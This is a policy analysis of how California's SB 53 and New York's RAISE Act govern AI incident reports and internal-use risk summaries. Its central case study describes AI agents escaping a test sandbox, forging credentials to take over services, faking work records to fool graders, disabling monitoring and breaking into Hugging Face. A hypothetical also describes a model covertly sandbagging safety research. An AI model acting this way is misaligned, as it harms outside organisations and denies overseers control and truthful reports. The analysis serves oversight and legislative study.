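The July 2025 version of SB 53 required only the first three items. The question about internal use is a useful addition because officials can learn from a "yes" that the incident arose inside the company, possibly with a model that nobody outside has seen. But it is close to a yes-or-no question. Companies do not have to include test results, logs, the amount of computing power used to train the model, or the developer's steps to prevent a repeat. A company could describe a very serious incident in two paragraphs and comply. It cannot legally make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should stop it from playing an incident down too far.

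If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report, but neither state requires one. This matters most in New York, where a company may know little after 72 hours. Its first report could consist mostly of open questions, and it could lawfully keep the answers to itself. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have required companies to answer follow-up questions. DWT notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. The department might use that power, which has no equivalent at Cal OES, to ask companies for more.

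### Three test cases

The conclusions below are the author's reading of the two laws, not a court's or a state agency's, and they assume both laws are in force.

Neither California nor New York requires an incident report for a jump in a model's abilities, however large, if nobody has stolen the weights, nobody is hurt, the model is under control and it has deceived no one. For example, a developer might test a new model and find that it can break into well-defended networks that defeated the previous version, or that it can do a month of AI research in a day. Under the abandoned fifth category, the developer would have had to report the hacking result if it was the first to cross a threshold in the company's protocol. The developer might not have had to report the research result, because the July text's list of dangerous capabilities did not include speeding up AI research, so reporting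 would have depended on whether the company had set a catastrophic-risk threshold for it.

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model and nobody is injured, no report is due. The category for access to weights does not apply without an injury. The theft does not count as catastrophic harm either, because catastrophic risk concerns incidents in which the model does something, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading control, and here people did the stealing. This is true even though SB 53 defines property to include intangible property and the weights of a leading model might well be worth more than $1 billion. The answer might be different if the model had copied itself out of the company. If somebody later used the stolen model to hurt people, the reporting period would start only when the developer discovered that, perhaps a year after the theft.

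This is the worst gap, because the federal government would want to know immediately if a rival state had one of the country's most capable models. The July 2025 text of SB 53 would have required a report within 15 days.

**Covert underperformance.** Suppose a developer uses its own frontier model for safety research, and the model deliberately underperforms without disclosing it. Staff see it abandon solutions that work and claim obstacles that don't exist. The developer then gives it matched tasks, some presented as safety research and some as other research, and finds that it does worse on the safety tasks.

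Several of the conditions seem to be met. Inventing obstacles is deceptive, and the people misled work for the developer. The comparison on matched tasks might fall under the exclusion for evaluations, but what staff saw during their work would not.

The condition about controls is harder to meet, because a model can escape a monitor's notice without subverting the monitor. The argument for reporting would be stronger if the model had secretly done bad work on a monitor that the company then relied on. Even then, the company would have to find that the behavior demonstrated a materially increased risk of a disaster on the statutory scale. The company could reasonably conclude that no report was due, and officials might then learn of the episode only if the company chose to publish it.

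### Narrow or broad triggers

Supporters of narrow triggers reasonably worry that broad ones would produce too many reports. Under the July 2025 text, an employee who opened a file of model weights without permission would have caused a reportable incident. An out-of-control coding agent that wiped a customer's database might have caused one too. Models also produce small false statements that mislead their developers, such as a report that a skipped test was run. An emergency-services agency that received hundreds of such reports could easily miss an important one, and writing them would take time that companies could have used to fix the problems.

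Industry groups also wanted legal certainty, and a company and a regulator can usually agree on whether an injury has occurred. In letters quoted in the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that companies could be investigated for what a model might make possible rather than what it had done. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked legislators to remove vague triggers. They added that a developer often cannot know about incidents in products that other firms build on its model, and that 15 days may be too short to establish the facts.

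A report due only after serious harm comes too late to warn the government. If an AI-assisted attack killed more than 50 people, officials would hear about it from the news within hours. A report two weeks later could still help prevent another attack by identifying the model and explaining how the attack happened. The California study by Bommasani and colleagues, which the committee quoted at length, pointed out that reporting systems in other fields also collect reports of near misses. The state laws require developers to report a near miss only if it involves a model deceiving its developer and meets the other conditions.

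The argument about certainty is also weaker than it looks, because legislators narrowed the deception category by adding the words about materially increased catastrophic risk, which are among the vaguest in the Act. The abandoned threshold trigger would have been clearer, because a company generally knows when it has concluded that a model crossed one of its own thresholds. It would also have produced few reports. If five developers each had four kinds of threshold with two levels each, they would file at most 40 reports in total, since only the first crossing of each level would count.

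But developers would have set the thresholds for that trigger themselves, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have set them high or put off deciding that a model had crossed one.

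## The first test: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. New York's law had not yet taken effect. Nobody died or was injured, so OpenAI had to report the break-in to California only if it met the conditions of the law's deception category.

### What happened between May and July 2026

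OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks. It tested many agents built on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more persistent research model that the company never planned to release. Staff switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that they could measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet.

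Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged messages through an internal software service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

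OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on July 21, that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The behavior had been developing for two months, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show:

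| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Tried to get around limits on internet access during training, and began leaving notes for one another | No response recorded |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through an internal service | At about this time, a team saw the messages and the forbidden access |
| June 26–July 4 | Took administrator control of the service | A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff let the test continue |
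| July 5–7 | Lost that access | Staff found the takeover, shut down the affected service, made repairs and resumed testing |
| July 8–10 | Found another way out and set up a new message board | No response recorded |
| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | No response recorded |
| July 19–20 | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Alerts on July 19 led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face on July 20 |

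The agents also got into systems belonging to others, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that the company did not know which model was involved, and that it had told law enforcement. OpenAI named itself as the source five days later.

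The law enforcement agencies are therefore the first government bodies known to have heard of the breach, although Hugging Face did not name them and could not yet tell them who was responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but does not give dates or name the agencies.

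Members of Congress knew about the breach by July 23, when two representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

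It is harder to tell when Cal OES and CAISI, the federal testing center, learned of the agents' behavior. At a California Assembly hearing on August 10, a Cal OES official said the state had learned of such incidents over the previous few weeks from voluntary public disclosure. John Lindsay of OpenAI said at the same hearing that the company had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with CAISI and its British counterpart. CAISI may have heard earlier in private, but there is no public evidence that anyone in government knew about the agents' behavior before July 16, seven weeks after a team inside OpenAI first noticed it.

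### The deception category applied to the breach

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the state laws arguably did not require a report in this case. The findings that OpenAI and METR published on August 26 change the answer for some of the reporting conditions.

The models were probably frontier models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, quotes the company describing the research model as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol". But outsiders cannot be certain, because only OpenAI's records of training compute could show whether both models exceeded 10^26 operations.

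There is now good evidence of deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR found that they had. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they researched ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their work. They developed a way to make a record show a different command from the one that had run. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained passages faked this way, all on a small scale.

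It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. OpenAI found that they were trying to fool the automated graders but saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Deceiving a developer's graders might count as deceiving the developer. But these graders were there to mark the test rather than contain the agents, so fooling them may not count as getting around OpenAI's controls.

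The agents got past OpenAI's network controls mostly by exploiting software flaws, which is closer to burglary than to fraud. Their use of forged credentials to gain administrator rights on an internal service better supports the argument that this condition was met, because a forged credential is deceptive in the ordinary sense of the word and here it defeated a control.

Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. The breach cost little money and hurt nobody, so it fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. They wrote that a greater ability to hack without human help makes the possible consequences of a failure more serious, but that most improvements in AI models do too.

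There is also a reasonable case that the breach was reportable. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both appear in the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. One of METR's investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". The breach surprised the whole industry, so it might qualify if "increased" risk means more risk than experts had previously believed. The evidence is much weaker if the term means that a disaster on the statutory scale had become measurably more likely. SB 53 does not specify which meaning applies, and OpenAI could have defended either reporting the breach or not reporting it.

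Arnold and Llerena also object that the duty to report under this category arises only once a company knows the facts that a report is meant to bring out. A company often cannot tell whether its model was deceptive, or how much risk an incident reveals, until it has investigated.

Even if SB 53 had applied, its deadline would have been too late to matter. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, so a report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. Reporting the takeover that staff found on July 5 could have warned officials much earlier. If a law had required that report within 72 hours, officials would have had it by July 8, three days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. With a 15-day deadline, it would not have been due until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

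### The exclusion for evaluations

SB 53's deception category excludes an evaluation only if it is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception itself. Some news coverage gave a simpler reason why OpenAI did not have to report, but described the exclusion too broadly. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

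ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a particular weakness in a program. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not designed to involve an attack on a real company, so they considered this condition arguably met. OpenAI also described the agents' actions as unintended. The behavior in May does not fit the exclusion either, because it occurred during training runs in which the agents had ordinary tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet.

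This difference affects how much the federal government can learn, because companies often run their most capable unreleased models in evaluations, with fewer safeguards than customers would get. If SB 53 exempted every evaluation, a developer would never have to report deception that appeared during one.

Legislative staff also described the law inaccurately in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's background paper for the August 10 hearing. They wrote that developers must report incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but left out the deception category, the only one that could have applied.

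### The Cal OES statement

At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, whether the office had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. According to CalMatters' transcript, Snow didn't say yes or no, but replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as she understood them: computing power, spending, death or injury to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception in that exchange.

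Snow's answer is the closest thing to an official ruling on the breach, but it is limited. He did not identify which condition had failed, and he partly attributed the point to Bauer-Kahan. He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their evidence about the falsified records. Lindsay, speaking for OpenAI, was more cautious and told the committee that he could not give a "categorical legal or policy classification" until the company finished its investigation.

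Cal OES does not appear to have changed its view afterwards. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the law.

Snow also told the committee that the state's cybersecurity center, part of Cal OES, had briefed developers on their SB 53 duties since the incidents. The center was still writing procedures for responding to reports of extreme AI risk. If OpenAI had filed a report in July, California would have had no settled plan for dealing with it.

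### What the public learned without a legal duty

The voluntary accounts contained far more than SB 53 would have required. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page reconstruction that Hugging Face published in late July. OpenAI added details on July 28 and 29, presented more at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and then published its technical report.

Arnold and Llerena had listed questions that a useful incident report should answer, such as how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar behavior before, and how quickly it told the victims. OpenAI's technical report answers all three. The date and short description on the state's form might not have answered any of them. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' own disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

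METR's investigation gave outsiders some way to check OpenAI's account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 full records of agents' reasoning and actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

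OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators agreed that several subjects would be out of scope:

- the earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems
- the way OpenAI had investigated the breach
- its planned remedies.

According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. METR could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not assess whether managers should have stopped them in May or June. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local it was still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

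OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also said that some drafting and redaction decisions were affected by the investigators' awareness that treating a company harshly might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, though the investigators stood by their conclusions. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would not need to be invited back.

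METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months, and that investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete records and interview staff.

### Related incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and the company published its findings on July 30. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. An outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and the organizations they broke into had names very similar to those of the fictional targets.

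SB 53 would have been even less likely to require reports of these cases, because Guru's account does not suggest that the models deceived Anthropic. Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. The law would not have required a report on that model even if somebody had been hurt. Guru asked whether legislators should lower the compute threshold.

Public disclosure can also lead other companies to check their own systems, which a confidential report might not do. Anthropic reviewed its logs because it had read about OpenAI's breach. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, Anthropic would have had that reason to check only if officials had passed on a warning.

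Meta disclosed a similar incident at about the same time. Snow named Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic when describing AI systems that gained unauthorized access to the live systems of real businesses, but he gave no details of Meta's case. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local, which summarized the Reuters report, noted that nobody had previously disclosed the hijacking and that SB 53 did not cover it.

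Another OpenAI incident comes closer to the deception category. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says the company reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Disabling a monitor subverts it, and agents doing internal work are not in a test designed to elicit deception. A duty to report would depend on whether the agents had used deception and whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

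### Attempts to strengthen SB 53

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI proposed changes to SB 53 on August 21. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

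This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, and the word "could" might extend it to some near misses. But it would not cover agents that took over only their developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did on July 19, or a model that simply became much better at hacking. The published summaries describe a duty to monitor for such conduct, but they do not make clear whether the developer would have to report its findings to the state.

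Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. The company supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who argued that the extra costs could form a regulatory "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had warned California's governor a year earlier that young companies often could not afford such costs. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary as well as convenient for OpenAI.

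Legislators had very little time to change the law because their session ended on August 31. No amendment appears to have passed. Mission Local was still describing the original reporting terms in September, and the governor's November announcement contained recommendations for stronger standards, not a new law.

### The attorney general's subpoena and lawsuit

State attorneys general got further with powers they already had. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in early September and served a subpoena on September 30. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving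 its AI models* (2026) describes California's subpoena as a response to a series of incidents, not only the Hugging Face breach.

On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the claims rest on general laws, not on a failure to report under SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also argues that OpenAI's practices endangered infrastructure, institutions and the public, creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares.

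Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end these practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

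Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, the public knew of at most about a third of them. SB 53's loss-of-control category required a report only if an incident caused death or bodily injury, so more than 80 such incidents could have occurred in California without OpenAI having to report any of them under that category. OpenAI may dispute what counts as losing control, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

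The investigation shows that a state with the power to demand detailed information from a developer can get it. But Bonta served the subpoena 71 days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and he had a reason to issue it only because the breach was already public. An attorney general cannot easily ask about an incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

The suit could also make companies less willing to disclose incidents. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report about disabled monitoring as evidence against the company. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that under a voluntary system, the companies that share the most would face more scrutiny than those that share little. A reporting duty that applied equally to every developer would reduce this disadvantage.

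### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the breach

Senator Scott Wiener has argued that California gave up a better law than SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits of leading developers and a way to shut down their models. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the breach "would have been covered by SB 1047", because it had several triggers.

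The bill's text gives his claim considerable support. Its final version would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The increase could come from a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or from a critical failure of technical controls. Neither condition required an injury or deception, and both describe what happened at OpenAI. The takeover that staff discovered on July 5 might have qualified, in which case the attorney general would have received a report before the attack on Hugging Face began.

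But SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued, as it could under SB 53, that agents trying to raise a test score did not demonstrably increase the risk of such harm. Wiener is probably right that the breach fits SB 1047 better than SB 53, but he cannot be certain that OpenAI would have had to report it. The audits support his case less, because they were to be annual and begin in 2026, so an auditor might not have visited before July.

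Newsom's office did not dispute Wiener's reading of SB 1047. Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson, replied that the governor had signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Her reply addresses the charge that Newsom did nothing, but not the argument about coverage. Cal OES cannot add a new kind of reportable incident by itself, so any update has to go through the legislature.

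Newsom's original reason for the veto has held up somewhat better. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was too small to be a frontier model. However, SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection also applies to the law he signed.

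## Confidential summaries of risk from models used inside the company

One of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California confidential summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if no incident has occurred. New York will require the same from January 1, 2027.

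These summaries are the state channel most likely to warn officials about a jump in capability, because they cover models before release and don't depend on someone being harmed first. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between companies' internal models and public ones to widen if developers use AI to speed up their own research. Governments that see only released models would then fall further behind. But what the state learns from the summaries depends on what the developer chooses to assess.

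### Who files, what they summarize and when

The California Legislature requires large frontier developers to summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. This duty applies only to those developers, and only for models above the compute threshold.

SB 53 does not define "internal use". The term surely covers engineers using an unreleased model to write code or run experiments. It is less clear whether it covers a model that staff have only tested. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions storage and use of a model separately, so a company could argue that theft of the model's weights is a storage risk and leave it out of its summary.

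The duty also covers only "catastrophic risk". If a developer finds that a new model can do a week of research in an hour, it has to tell the state only if the finding is part of an assessment of one of the disasters listed in the statute. In practice it often would be, because large developers must have a framework for managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Assessing that risk honestly would be hard without describing how capable the model is.

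By default, a developer files a summary every three months. If the first period began when SB 53 took effect, a developer on this schedule would have filed three summaries by the end of September 2026, with a fourth due around the end of December. But a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to agree, and the law does not define "reasonable". A company could choose to file every six months because its assessments take that long, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that this was unreasonable.

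New York also lets a developer request a different schedule, but its terms are stricter because the office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to the change, according to IRMI.

The 2024 Commerce proposal also had a quarterly schedule, but it asked for more:

| | California | New York | 2024 Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Summary of any risk assessment | Summary of any risk assessment | Notice of covered models and clusters, then answers to detailed questions |
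| Plans for new models | Not required | Not required | Next six months |
| Quarter with nothing to report | No filing required | No filing required | Company must affirm that it has nothing to report |
| Follow-up questions | No power to require answers | Possible if the office makes a rule | Answers due within 30 days |

### How often and how thoroughly a developer must assess

Neither state sets a minimum frequency for these assessments or specifies which tests they must include. The closest thing to a standard is the developer's own frontier AI framework, which must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The company must follow its framework, so if it has promised there to test every model before engineers use it widely, California can penalize it for failing to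 do so.

But the company writes the promise and can change it by publishing a new version with a justification. It also decides what counts as extensive use. Suppose a developer assesses internal risk every January and July, and files a summary at the end of each quarter. On February 1, some of its staff start using a new model that is far better than the last one. If the developer considers this limited use, it might not assess the model until July, and Cal OES would first read about it on September 30, eight months after staff began using it. A more careful developer could assess the same model in February and report by March 31, but the law might allow either schedule.

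The phrase "any assessment" could include an engineer's two-page memo, but a company might argue that it means only formal assessments under its framework. On either reading, a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Cal OES would therefore have trouble telling whether a developer that sent no summary had broken the law or had made no assessment.

Arnold and Llerena see a bad incentive in requiring a company to report only when it assesses a risk. If no law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company can report less by assessing less often or less rigorously. A company with good safety staff may still assess risks often and rigorously, but it would then give the state more information than a careless competitor does.

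### What a summary can leave out

The law does not specify what a summary must contain, so the developer does not have to provide test results, say how uncertain it is, or even name the models. The law bans materially misleading statements, except those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A confidential summary can be less informative than a public document in one respect. When a developer redacts something it publishes under SB 53, it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. These rules do not cover the summaries, so a developer can leave out an awkward result without saying so, and an official may not know to ask about it.

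Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check what they claim. For internal-use summaries, California relies mostly on trust, because SB 53 does not give Cal OES a right to inspect a company or demand the full assessment. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for failing to send a compliant summary, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be required to send one. The attorney general would also need some reason to suspect that a summary was missing or inadequate.

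Outsiders have even less information. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES invites "periodic summaries" on its portal page but does not say there how many it has received, and its deputy director did not say at the August hearing. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 is about critical safety incidents, so it need not mention the summaries. New York's annual report, due from 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. Either state could publish a list of the companies that had filed, which would let outsiders check basic compliance without revealing trade secrets.

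### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

In November 2026 the public learned a good deal about internal AI use at Anthropic from sources unrelated to SB 53. The most detailed was METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR's team spent eleven weeks on the work, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

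METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

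Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

A doubling is more dramatic than it sounds, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

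1. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the training methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the figure at two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of the amount of work. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
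3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so they need still more help to keep up the faster pace. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive.

The tenfold figure is uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

People who studied only released models could have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had been steady apart from a single jump with Mythos. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that argument no longer held. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected less, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

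The public cannot check METR's whole case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

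### Anthropic's own risk reports

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private wording was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

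METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the main indicators in the private version. It thought that calling this about two would have informed readers better than calling it below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had therefore understated the acceleration in August, though the number it published was not necessarily false.

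Anthropic's February report had weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report depended heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, which Anthropic only summarized. A state official with only a summary would have struggled to find these problems.

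### The disclosure in Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. It amended the statement on November 2 and November 10, according to *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* (梁, 2026), a Chinese article comparing the two versions.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In the November 10 amendment, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models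 rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic also disclosed in the amendment that a model had gained administrator rights with a password it had found.

An S-1 is public, so any federal official could read the statement that day. The federal government got a clear warning through securities law, but mostly by luck. Anthropic had to file because it was selling shares, and its lawyers had to consider what investors would need to know. A company that stays private does not have to file an S-1, however fast its models are improving.

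### What a state official might have missed

Anthropic's summaries to California are confidential, so any comparison with them is an inference. If Anthropic filed at the end of September and used the public wording of its August report, an official at Cal OES would have read that research was speeding up by less than a factor of two. The official would not have known that the central estimate was almost two, that Anthropic thought a higher figure plausible, or that one indicator pointed to 1.97.

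The next summary on the default schedule would be due around December 31, seven weeks after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Delays also matter more when progress is faster. If the rate of progress doubles, AI advances as much in the three months between summaries as it previously did in six.

Even the December summary might not mention the threshold, because Anthropic based its statement partly on future models. The state duty concerns risk from the internal use of a company's frontier models, and a company could reasonably read that as covering only models it already has. The law therefore might not require the forecast, which would be the most useful part of the warning for officials.

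Cal OES may also have known more than the public did. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to keep information from competitors, who cannot read a confidential filing. Anthropic could therefore have sent the state its private August report, or the evidence it removed from METR's publication. SB 53 allows a summary that detailed, but also a single reassuring paragraph.

### Proposals for periodic reports with minimum contents

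Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus more on models that the public cannot use, with periodic reports and minimum requirements for the assessments behind them. They cite an argument by METR and similar organizations that reporting on a fixed schedule saves time and removes an incentive to rush assessments. If an assessment is due only when a company releases a model, staff may hurry to finish it by the launch date.

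They do not set out a full list of contents, but METR's work at Anthropic suggests some. According to Mowshowitz, the company gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, and forecasts for a future model. A useful state report could include:

- the most capable models in internal use, and what staff use them for
- their test results, compared with those of earlier models
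- the developer's best estimate of any acceleration in its research, with the range it considers plausible
- any threshold in its own policy that it has crossed or expects to cross soon.

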